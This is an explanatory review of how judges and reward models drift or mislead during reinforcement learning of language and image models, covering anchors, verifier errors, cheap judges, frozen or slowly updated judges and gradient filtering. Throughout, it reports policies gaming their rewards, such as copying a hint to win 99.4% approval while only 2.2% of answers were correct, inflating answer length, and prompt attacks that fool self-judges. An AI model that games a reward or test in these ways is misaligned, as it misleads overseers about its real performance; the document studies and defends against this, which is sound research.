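Preference labels show which answer is better but not how good either one is, so each newly fitted reward model can score answers at a different overall level. A rise in average reward from 2 to 4 between rounds may therefore not mean that the policy improved. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

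Differences in the spread of scores have more direct effects. In the standard RLHF objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so a new reward model with more widely spread scores lets the policy move further from its reference, even if the developer changes no settings. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of this effect from the advantages.

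When developers combine reward models from several rounds, the scale of the scores matters again. Suppose the first round's model gives scores between 4 and 6 and the second's gives scores between −1 and 1. The second model's score is then always lower, so the first model does not affect the minimum. Developers need to put the scores on a common scale before taking a minimum or an average.

Labels with a fixed meaning avoid much of this problem. In every round, a score of 1 from DeepSeek's verifier is supposed to mean that a proof is complete and rigorous, and experts can check whether it still does. Cooper's reward model learns only from the difference between its scores for two solutions, so its training doesn't fix the overall level of those scores, although its average reward happened to stay steady.

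## How few outside labels can keep the judge accurate

Each round of retraining a reward model takes a new batch of labels, often a thousand or more. Developers can instead get outside scores for the answers the judge is most likely to get wrong, and use these scores, called anchors, to correct the reward directly. They have a labelling budget, so they must decide how many answers to score, which ones, and at which steps.

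### Drift-triggered anchors

Chen and Pan designed such a method for image generators that score their own pictures. They had found that these models exploit a frozen judge and damage a shared one. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and each step uses 12 pictures for one prompt.

1. For the first 250 steps, the judge changes along with the policy. The algorithm then saves a copy of the judge and takes all later self-assigned rewards from this locked copy.
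2. At every later step, the locked judge and the still-moving judge both score the 12 pictures. Let $h$ be the moving judge's score for a picture minus the locked judge's score.
3. The algorithm averages $h^2$ over the group and smooths the result over time. A step triggers when the smoothed value is high compared with the last 200 steps.
4. At a triggered step, three outside scorers rate the three pictures with the largest $h$. Their average rating replaces the self-assigned reward for those pictures.
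5. The other nine pictures keep their self-assigned scores, plus a correction estimated from the pictures with outside scores.

The outside scorers are frozen models of human preference. They can only score finished pictures, while the model's own judge uses an internal representation, so most of the compute for an anchor goes to rendering and rating the picture.

With three anchors in a group of 12, a triggered step gets outside scores for a quarter of its pictures. To cover 1/16 of all pictures, a quarter of steps must trigger, so the threshold is the 75th percentile of recent values. The policy makes 21,000 pictures after the lock, and about 1,300 get outside scores. At 1/64 coverage, one step in 16 triggers and about 330 pictures get them. Because the threshold is relative to recent values, the algorithm would use much of its quota of outside scores even if the judge hardly drifted.

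To make the two kinds of score comparable, the algorithm finds the outside rating's percentile among ratings of the original model's pictures. It converts that percentile to standard deviations, so the 84th percentile becomes about +1. It then fits a line, $b_0+b_1h$, to the differences between the outside and self-assigned scores.

In training, the slope $b_1$ was negative, so pictures that the moving judge inflated more got larger deductions. Suppose the fitted correction is $0.2-1.5h$. A picture with a self-assigned score of 1.0 and an $h$ of 0.6 drops to 0.3, while one with a score of 0.7 and an $h$ of 0.1 rises to 0.75. The correction reverses their order, which adding the same amount to both scores could not do.

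$h$ measures only how the judge has changed since the lock, so it misses errors that both judges share. If both overrate a picture equally, $h$ is zero and the picture gets no priority, even though the policy may be exploiting that error. In the run without anchors, the gap between the judges tracked falling quality, with a correlation of −0.89, but two quantities that change steadily during training will often correlate strongly.

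### Results at different budgets

Chen and Pan compared the method with outside scoring of every picture. The times are for Scale-RAE.

| Source of reward | Pictures scored outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.495 | 0.730 | – |
| Locked judge alone | none | 0.449 | 0.694 | 2.51 |
| The three outside scorers | all | 0.515 | 0.743 | 7.43 |
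| An outside vision-language judge | all | 0.560 | 0.768 | 10.38 |
| Locked judge and anchors | 1/16 | 0.544 | 0.755 | 2.64 |
| The same with a denser reward | 1/16 | 0.585 | 0.780 | 2.88 |
| Full method | 1/16 | 0.602 | 0.792 | 2.91 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 2.72 |
| Full method | 1/64 | 0.535 | 0.756 | – |

On Scale-RAE, the full method scored 15.3 points higher than the lock alone. Of those points, 9.5 came from adding anchors on a fixed schedule, 4.1 from the denser reward, and 1.7 from choosing when and where to place anchors together with the correction to the other pictures.

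The denser reward is the sum of four scores from the locked judge, one for the original picture and three for copies with increasing amounts of noise. To score well, a picture must match its prompt clearly enough for the judge to detect the match through noise, which leaves less room to exploit quirks in a single score. Chen and Pan don't report a run that used the denser reward without anchors. With fixed anchors on only 1/64 of pictures, the model trained on this reward reached 0.501, barely above the untrained model, so the denser reward probably can't replace outside information.

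The policy trained with the full method also scored higher than the one trained by the vision-language judge that scored every picture, 0.602 to 0.560. The two policies differed in more than the number of outside scores, because the vision-language judge is a different model from the three outside scorers and its policy did not get the denser reward. With anchors alone, the policy scored 0.544, slightly below the one trained by that judge. People still preferred the full method's pictures to those of the judge-trained policy. On 100 prompts, most raters chose the full method's picture as the better match on 58 and the judge-trained policy's on 34.

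More anchors did not always help. When the three outside scorers rated every picture, the policy reached only 0.515, and raising the full method's coverage from 1/16 to 1/4 lowered its score from 0.602 to 0.584. Outside scorers also have weaknesses, which a policy trained only on their ratings can learn to exploit. Their ratings rose by 1.39 standardised units when they supplied all the reward and by only 0.34 under the full method, yet the full method's policy did much better on GenEval.

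Placing anchors carefully helped most when they were scarce. When both used the denser reward, the full method beat a fixed schedule by 0.2 points at 1/4 coverage, 1.7 at 1/16 and 3.4 at 1/64. At 1/16 coverage, choosing the most inflated pictures instead of random ones added 1.3 points by itself.

Locking the judge also reduced the number of anchors needed. Chen and Pan tested this without the denser reward and measured the change in the outside scorers' ratings. With the judge locked, ratings fell by 0.36 at 1/64 coverage. With the judge still changing, they fell by 0.59 at 1/16 coverage and by 0.27 at 1/4 coverage, which uses 16 times as many anchors as 1/64.

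### A KL penalty limits movement in every direction

A KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, needs no outside scores. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths, with five runs each. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the drop in outside ratings shrank from 1.19 to 0.07, but the gain in self-assigned reward also shrank, from 3.89 to 0.69. None of the 35 runs matched anchored training's gain of 1.9 while keeping the drop in outside ratings below 0.17.

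The pictures that exploited the judge were still typical of the original model, so a penalty on distance from that model could not target them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the runs with the penalty used a judge that was still changing, while the anchored run used a fixed one. Self-assigned reward is also a poor measure of learning here, since the study is about how that reward misleads. But at every penalty strength, the average outside rating ended lower than it started, so the penalty limited the damage but did not lead to improvement.

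*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, shows that if the policy's KL divergence from its reference is $K$, the share of its answers that are wrong but approved can differ from the reference's share by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. The bound limits decreases as well as increases, so a KL penalty can also slow the removal of errors that the reference policy already makes.

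### When a fixed verifier raises reward and lowers correctness

Moya and colleagues analyse a verifier that never changes. It approves every correct answer, but also some wrong ones. The average reward $R$ is then the approval rate. If $w$ is the share of approved answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is $a=R(1-w)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training,

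$$\dot a=(1-w)\,\dot R-R\,\dot w.$$

The first term is the gain in correctness from approving more answers, and the second is the loss from a larger share of approved answers being wrong. Correctness falls whenever the loss exceeds the gain. If approval rises from 60% to 70% while the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 48% to 42%.

Whether $w$ grows depends on how the three kinds of answer are related in the policy's weights. Let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_N$ be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, approved errors and rejected answers. In the idealised case of exact, continuous gradient ascent, $w$ grows if and only if

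$$(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_N)+w\,\lVert s_E-s_C\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours approved errors over correct answers. The second is never negative, and it increases with $w$ because approved errors contribute more to the update when the policy writes more of them. Approved errors can therefore reinforce themselves once they are common enough.

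In a toy problem with known answers, the first term began at −1 and the second at $4w$, where $w$ is the share of approved answers that were wrong at the start. When $w$ was 10%, the sum was −0.6 and correctness improved throughout. At 30%, the sum was +0.2 and correctness rose briefly before falling. At 50%, the sum was +1.0 and correctness fell from the beginning. Another run kept $w$ at 30% but changed the features of the rejected answers so that the first term began at −3. Correctness then kept improving, so the verifier's error rate alone did not determine the outcome.

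#### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from a complete record of training which approved answers are wrong. Two worlds could have the same verifier, yet the approved answers that are correct in one could be wrong in the other. The policy would write the same answers in both, get the same rewards and receive the same updates, so the records would be identical. An update that removes errors in one world would remove correct answers in the other. The ambiguity in the earlier reward curve example therefore applies to every score, gradient and weight that a developer could log.

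The proof assumes that any approved answer could be wrong. In practice, developers know things about the task that rule out many possibilities. For example, they know that an empty program is not a solution. A monitor with that knowledge can catch some errors without labels, but it isn't guaranteed to catch the rest.

### Auditing some of the approved answers

An audit reveals whether an approved answer is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the policy's update and leave the verifier as it is. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average reward and $e$ the probability that the policy writes one of the audited errors. The new update is

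$$g-\lambda\left(\nabla e-\frac{g\cdot\nabla e}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The part in brackets is the direction that makes audited errors more likely, after removing any component along the reward gradient. Subtracting it pushes against those errors without changing how fast approval is rising at that moment. Since every approved answer is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

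Without that projection, making the errors less likely can also make similar correct answers less likely, as happened early in one of the toy experiments. Even with it, the correction must outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. The argument also depends on the verifier approving every correct answer. If it rejects some, training can make those rarer while the correction works as intended on the approved ones.

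The researchers tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

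After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier approved 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every approved answer, 97.2% were correct. When each approved answer had a one-in-four chance of being audited, the figure was still 95.2%.

These results are impressive, but the task suits sparse auditing unusually well. The main trick is the same in every prompt, so each audited example helps suppress it in all the others. If a policy used ten unrelated tricks, the audits would have to find each one.

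Very low audit rates also add noise. To estimate the correction from random audits, the algorithm can weight each error by the inverse of its chance of being audited. At an audit rate of 1/4, each error counts four times, and at 1/100 it counts a hundred times. The estimate is right on average, but an update based on one or two heavily weighted errors could easily make the judge less accurate.

This estimate requires every approved answer to have some chance of an audit. Chen and Pan's rule finds inflated scores efficiently, but it never checks pictures outside the top three, so its audits can't show how often the judge is wrong overall. Keeping a few random audits alongside the targeted ones would provide that estimate and occasionally catch errors the drift signal misses.

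### Training with cheap judges and no anchors

If a cheap fixed judge is accurate enough, developers may not need anchors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench. They also trained the largest on finance and law questions from PRBench. Each question comes with a rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge decides which criteria an answer meets. They screened 52 models and used 12 of them as judges during training, with no updates to the judge and no effective KL penalty.

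Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts used to measure the judges' accuracy and score the trained policies. The table shows results on the hard HealthBench questions. The approval gap is the judge's approval rate for criteria that the answer meets minus its approval rate for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. The gap is approximate because it is calculated here from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

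| Judge used in training | Agreement with references | Approval gap | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.53 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
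| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Most judges produced large improvements. Qwen3 Next 80B was 16 points less accurate than GPT-OSS-20B, yet the 8B policy did about equally well with either. This roughly matches the earlier formula for the learning signal, in which a smaller positive gap weakens the updates without reversing them. LFM2's gap was close to zero, and both smaller policies trained with it ended up worse than they started.

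Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Gemma's tokens are much cheaper. Across the three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point lower than those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, but 6.2 points on HealthBench's mixed set of hard and easier questions.

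These figures probably make Gemma 4 26B look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked it after seeing the training results. They also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. They didn't train a policy on verdicts from any of the three reference models, so the study can't show how much better an expensive judge of that quality would have been.

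#### Failures that agreement did not predict

The Qwen3 8B judge agreed with the references about as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet training with it halved the 8B policy's score. The 8B policy and the judge began as the same model, but self-grading can't be the only cause, because the judge also harmed the 4B and 1.7B policies. The researchers could not explain the failure.

They also found that the judges' accuracy explained about 65% of the variation between their training results across all three policy sizes, with the Qwen3 8B judge left out. For the 8B policy alone, with that judge included, the best of several agreement measures explained only about 10%.

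On PRBench, answers also grew longer with every judge, from an average of about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The share rose from 9% to 96% in a finance run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The policy trained in that run scored 0.38 on the mixed finance questions, while most of the others scored about 0.45, even though GPT-OSS-120B was one of the most accurate judges.

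Longer answers can meet more of a rubric's criteria, so some of the growth may have been useful. It may also have exploited the judges' preference for long answers, and the researchers ran no test that could separate the two. When LFM2 trained the 1.7B policy on HealthBench, the answers instead shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

### Why a cheap judge can work and still need checking

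Errors do more harm when the policy can learn to cause them. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues mention, random errors in up to 20% of the rewards for code lowered performance by only about one point. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors. The digit verifier, by contrast, made the same mistake every time the model copied the hint, so training could have made hint-copying more common even if it was rare at first. Rubrics may offer some protection, because a trick that fools the judge on one criterion earns only part of the reward.

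Training length matters too. The HealthBench runs lasted about 100 policy updates and the PRBench runs about 50, while Chen and Pan's runs lasted 2,000. Over-optimisation typically improves true quality before damaging it, so a cheap judge could look good enough after 100 updates and fail later. The models and learning rates differ too much to compare the update counts directly, but the results don't show that these judges would stay safe in longer runs.

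The positive results also depend on the references. Two experts found no errors in 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and all three reference models agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in a larger sample. These checks suggest that ordinary mistakes are rare, but the references could share the cheap judges' preference for long answers. If so, the policies' scores would rise as their answers got longer, even if the answers didn't get better.

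These results are consistent with the proof that training records can't reveal errors the judge approved. A cheap judge may work well on most tasks, but its own scores can't confirm that it works on a particular one. Plesner and colleagues could see signs of the worst failures in their logs, such as answers that shrank to about one token, but they needed grades from outside models to measure whether the other policies had improved and by how much.

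Their data also suggest how to divide a small set of labels. The 454 criteria in forty HealthBench tasks were enough to identify LFM2 as a poor judge before training, since it agreed with the references on only 49% of them, compared with 78% for Gemma 4 26B. The same labels did not reveal the problem with the Qwen3 8B judge, which scored 76%. Developers with a few hundred labels could use some to reject judges that are close to guessing, but they should keep a substantial share for answers that the policy writes during training.

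## Freezing, delaying and constraining changes to the judge

Developers can limit how much a judge changes, as well as using labels and anchors to correct it after it goes wrong. Limiting change requires no outside labels. The strictest option is to take every score from a frozen copy of the starting model. A looser option is to score with a copy that follows the policy slowly. The loosest is to use the same weights for the policy and the judge but weaken the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts.

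### A frozen copy of the starting model

Freezing the judge stops training from changing it but requires storing a second copy of the weights. GRPO runs with a KL penalty usually store one already, as the reference model. The copy can be taken after training has begun, and Chen and Pan freeze theirs after a 250-step warm-up.

A fixed judge also makes experiments easier to interpret. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models on chemistry tasks, freezes its judge so that any improvement must come from the policy, and because a shifting reward makes it harder to tell which outputs deserve credit.

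Zhu and colleagues tested how well freezing protects a policy when the training prompts are chosen to mislead the judge. Their Re-Ranking attack favours prompts on which the model's verdicts differ most from GPT-5's. Their Preamble attack adds a short learned text before each prompt, which raises the model's score for its own answer without changing GPT-5's verdict. The table shows answer quality for Llama-3.1-8B on the safety prompts, which started at 89.9%.

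| Attack | Judge | Round 1 (points) | Rounds 2–3 (points) | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-Ranking | Changes with the policy | −2.5 | −12.9 | 74.5% |
| Re-Ranking | Frozen | −2.5 | +0.3 | 87.7% |
| Preamble | Changes with the policy | −9.3 | −9.3 | 71.3% |
| Preamble | Frozen | −8.8 | +1.6 | 82.7% |

Freezing could not prevent the first loss, because in round 1 both versions take their labels from the same starting model, but it did prevent the later damage. This is better evidence for freezing than the label-flipping experiment, because the misleading prompts stayed in use throughout, while the label-flipping experiment corrupted only the first round's labels.

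These runs were short, though, and Chen and Pan's frozen judge went stale over 2,000 steps.

### A copy that follows the policy slowly

A slowly updated judge moves a small part of the way towards the policy after each training step. If $\theta_k$ are the policy's weights at step $k$ and $\bar\theta_k$ the judge's, then

$$\bar\theta_k=\alpha_k\,\bar\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k.$$

This is an exponential moving average. With $\alpha_k=1$ the judge is frozen, and with $\alpha_k=0$ it is the current policy.

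In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such a copy as a teacher for mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy and the teacher each write eight answers to every question. The teacher's most common final answer becomes the label, and each of the policy's answers earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then updates the policy.

The policy has to match the teacher's answers, which take many updates to change. It therefore can't raise its score simply by making its own answers more consistent, as it could under a majority-vote reward.

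The researchers raised $\alpha_k$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher's weights moved 1% of the way toward the policy's at each step at first and 0.01% at the end. After 300 steps on this schedule, the starting model still accounts for about a fifth of the teacher's weights, and most of the rest comes from the policy's first 200 steps.

The table shows accuracy after training on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. AMC is a set of competition problems.

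| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B: MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 39.2% | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| Policy's own majority | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 76.7% | 17.9% |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 49.8% | 78.6% | 19.7% |
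| Answer key | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 49.4% | 78.2% | 25.9% |

The slowly updated teacher beat the frozen one in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 5.6 points, probably because its labels were better. In a run with Qwen3-4B, the updated teacher's labels became steadily more accurate, while the frozen teacher's stayed at about 25% correct.

Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% on GSM8K after training on the teacher's labels, higher than after training on the answer key. Much of its gain on GSM8K probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, since before training it solved 72% of MATH500 but only 28% of the easier GSM8K. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's labels were better than the correct ones. Training on the answer key led to higher scores on MATH500 and AMC, by 6 and 7 points respectively.

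The majority-vote row makes that method look safer than it is, because the published MATH500 score of 73.4% for Qwen3-4B comes from before the run collapsed. Afterwards, the model scored 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues saw no collapse with the slowly updated teacher on any model or training set. A second version of their method has no separate teacher and labels each question using the policy's answers to a reworded copy of that question. This version stayed stable on one training set but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

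The delay may only postpone the problem, because if the policy settles on a wrong answer, the teacher eventually adopts it too. The longest runs lasted only about 330 steps. In a 1,000-step run on the same schedule, the starting model's share of the teacher would fall below 1%.

### Past and future answers

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep old answers in the training loop instead of an old judge. They found that in ordinary self-rewarding training, the winning and losing answers become more alike. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers' gradients, and the paper shows that this difference vanishes as the model's internal representations of the answers converge.

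Their method uses answers from a past model and a future one:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the loser.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the winner, it takes the winner's place.
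5. DPO on the improved pairs, again starting from the current model, produces the next model.

Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of the ordinary method. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Training | Rounds | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | – | 6.0% | 8.7% |
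| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Past answers only | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Past and future answers | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

The old answers produced most of the gain. The method helped much less with the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, whose win rate was 33.7% with the method and 32.9% with ordinary self-rewarding.

None of this freezes the judge. The current model does all the scoring, so its verdicts can drift just as they do in ordinary self-rewarding. Old answers may make judging easier, because once the policy has improved, even a mediocre judge will usually prefer a new answer to an old one. But they can also strengthen a bias. If the judge favors a flaw that became common during training, the old answers will keep losing because they lack it.

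In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results, and the 13-billion-parameter version improved both the ordinary method and their own, so the model's own judgments were still limiting the policy.

### Filtering the updates

Zhu and colleagues' Projection Decoupling lets the judge keep sharing weights with the policy, but reduces the effect of each policy update on the model's verdicts. It starts from 16 probes, each a training question with an answer the model wrote before self-judging training began. The probes need no labels, because the method uses them only to find which weight changes would alter the verdicts.

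For each probe $(x_i,y_i)$, the verdict score measures how strongly the model favours approval. On the safety task it is

$$\ell_i(\theta)=\log p_\theta(\text{SAFE}\,|\,x_i,y_i)-\log p_\theta(\text{UNSAFE}\,|\,x_i,y_i).$$

A score of zero means the model assigns the two verdicts equal probability. The gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta\ell_i$ is the direction in weight space that raises this score fastest.

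At the start of each round, the algorithm computes the 16 gradients and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $J$. Together they span a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, and any small change to the weights at right angles to it leaves all 16 verdict scores almost unchanged. To describe the subspace, the algorithm needs a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. It gets one cheaply from the 16-by-16 matrix $JJ^\top=U\Lambda U^\top$, where $U$ holds the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ the positive eigenvalues:

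$$Q=J^\top U\Lambda^{-1/2}.$$

During the round, the algorithm filters every policy gradient $g$:

$$\hat g=g-\alpha\,QQ^\top g.$$

The product $QQ^\top g$ is the part of the gradient that lies in the protected subspace, and the strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the moving average.)

#### An example in two dimensions

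Suppose the model has only two weights, the policy gradient is $(3,4)$, and the protected direction is $(1,0)$. The part of the gradient along the protected direction is $(3,0)$. At a strength of 0.5, the filter removes half of it:

$$\hat g=(3,4)-0.5\times(3,0)=(1.5,\,4).$$

The second weight moves as far as it would without the filter, and the first moves half as far. If a probe's verdict gradient is $(2,0)$, a small step of size $\eta$ along the original gradient would change its verdict score by $6\eta$, while the same step along the filtered gradient would change it by $3\eta$. At a strength of 1, the filtered gradient would be $(0,4)$, and the verdict score wouldn't change.

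With more weights, the same thing happens to all 16 probes, since $J\hat g=(1-\alpha)Jg$. This is only approximate, because the verdict gradients change with the weights and the algorithm recomputes them only once per round.

In practice, the researchers filter the step computed by Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately. Filtering before Adam would be less reliable, because the rescaling could turn the update back towards the protected directions.

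#### Results with misleading prompts

The next table shows answer quality after three rounds. Two controls test whether smaller updates alone could explain the benefit. One uses the ordinary update direction with the step sizes of the protected run. The other removes a random subspace from the update and rescales the step to the length the real filter would give.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B, Re-Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, Re-Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary prompts |
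|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.6% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| No protection | – | 74.5% | 92.2% |
| Smaller steps | 67.3% | 79.4% | – |
| Random projection | 66.2% | 79.9% | – |
| Frozen judge | 79.4% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Projection Decoupling | 81.7% | 85.2% | 91.9% |

A random 16-dimensional subspace contains almost none of an update to billions of weights, so random projection amounts to training with smaller steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, both controls recovered about half of Projection Decoupling's 10.7-point gain over unprotected training. The choice of directions seems to account for the rest. On Qwen-2.5-7B, that choice made a difference of more than 14 points.

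Neither Projection Decoupling nor the frozen judge is clearly better. Projection Decoupling scored 2.3 points higher on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the frozen judge scored 2.5 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. After the first round, Qwen-2.5-7B had fallen to 79.1% with the frozen judge, and Projection Decoupling was already ahead. All versions still took their labels from the same starting model in that round, so at least part of Projection Decoupling's advantage came from a less harmful policy update rather than a better judge. Each result comes from a single run, so a repeat could change the order.

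The method added only 2.4% to training time on Llama-3.1-8B. Using 128 probes instead of 16 raised answer quality under attack from 85.2% to 86.5%, but the probe gradients took more than eight times as long to compute. The probes need to match the task. When the researchers trained on general-knowledge questions under attack but kept the safety probes, answer quality rose only from 27.7% to 30.5%.

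#### A model that starts as a poor judge

Projection Decoupling also helped Llama-3.2-3B, which had collapsed from 88.6% to 45.4% without any attack. With the method, the model ended at 84.4%, avoiding most of the drop but still doing worse than without training. Its self-reward fidelity fell from 71.8% to 67.9%. The method lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the other three models, which were stable without protection.

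### Protection also preserves mistakes

A judge that changes less keeps its early errors along with its early skill. If the starting model approves most tidy but wrong answers, a frozen copy will approve them throughout training. The filter also makes it harder for the model to stop approving them, because it limits changes to wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much useful learning their filter removes. They used a separate set of labelled judgments to estimate whether each removed part of an update would have made the judge more or less accurate. The shares below are for Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 0.5, weighted by squared length.

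| Training prompts | Would have improved the judge | Would have harmed it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.2% | 40.1% | 14.7% |
| Re-Ranking | 15.1% | 76.0% | 8.9% |

The filter removed mostly harmful changes under attack, but slightly more good changes than bad in ordinary training. With the filter at full strength, fidelity in ordinary training ended at 84.9%, about where it started, while without the filter it rose to 91.1%. The researchers note that a filter could keep the beneficial changes if it could identify them, but that would require a signal of correctness, which the unlabelled probes don't provide.

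*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of projection to protect general abilities during safety training. It derives the protected directions from the model's loss on reference data for skills such as reasoning and coding. These data provide a standard for good performance, which a verdict score lacks.

Other experiments also suggest that a fixed judge can limit training. *J-Zero* (2026) trains three models together, one that writes problems, one that answers them and one that judges the answers. A version with a frozen judge kept up with the full version at first, then fell behind. *J-Zero* attributes this to the answering model reaching the limit of what the judge could distinguish. The answering model could also produce a similar curve by exploiting the frozen judge.

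*RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge with a checker that shares its weights and audits its reasoning. When the checker was instead frozen at the base model, the judge levelled off at 62.7% on the SV-Hard benchmark. A larger frozen checker with 27 billion parameters brought the judge to 73.1%, so a strong frozen checker can work much better than a weak one. On HealthBench, however, the judge scored 79.8% with the larger frozen checker and 85.9% when judge and checker improved together.

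Developers can freeze the judge and replace it only when a new one proves better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, but every evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with challengers on a held-out set of objective or human labels. If a challenger does better, the system adopts it, deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and rescores earlier work as needed, so it never mixes scores from the two.

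This gate keeps out challengers that do worse on the labelled set but, like any check on a fixed set, it misses errors the set doesn't cover. The system can partly offset this by also rewarding challengers for rejecting adversarial outputs that the previous evaluator accepted.

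## Self-judging without outside labels

Freezing a judge or filtering its updates can keep it from getting worse, but neither gives it anything to learn from. Other methods try to improve the judge using signals the model already produces, such as repeated verdicts, the scores of its previous version, or the probability it assigns to each answer. They rely on many of the model's mistakes being inconsistent. If a model prefers answer A to answer B in three readings and B to A in a fourth, at least one verdict is wrong, and training can push it towards the majority verdict. This can remove random errors, but not an error the model makes every time, because then all its signals agree.

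These methods add no outside labels during training. Some of the models had learned from labelled data beforehand, including examples of judging.

### Judging the judgments

After the seed data, the model in the original self-rewarding loop trained only on its answers, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains the judging too. The model writes several judgments of an answer, then acts as a "meta-judge" to pick better and worse ones. It then trains on these pairs of judgments with DPO, as it does on pairs of answers.

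The trained model gave better answers than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its starting point, and than a model trained with ordinary self-rewarding. Its verdicts also correlated more closely with those of people and GPT-4. The researchers had to add a length control because answers otherwise became much longer.

The judge's correlation with human judgments is good evidence that it improved. But the meta-judge uses the same weights as the judge, so if the model overrates confident writing, it may do so both when judging answers and when evaluating those judgments.

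### Agreement between models and between signals

*CREAM* (2024) scores answers with the reward implied by DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and relies less on preferences when the current and previous models rank the answers differently. With Llama 3, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.4% to 81.7% over two rounds, but fell to 77.5% without this adjustment. The method also did better on four multiple-choice benchmarks. These results are scored against answer keys, so a grader's bias toward long answers can't affect them. However, a model inherits most of its predecessor's errors, and comparing their rankings won't reveal the errors they share.

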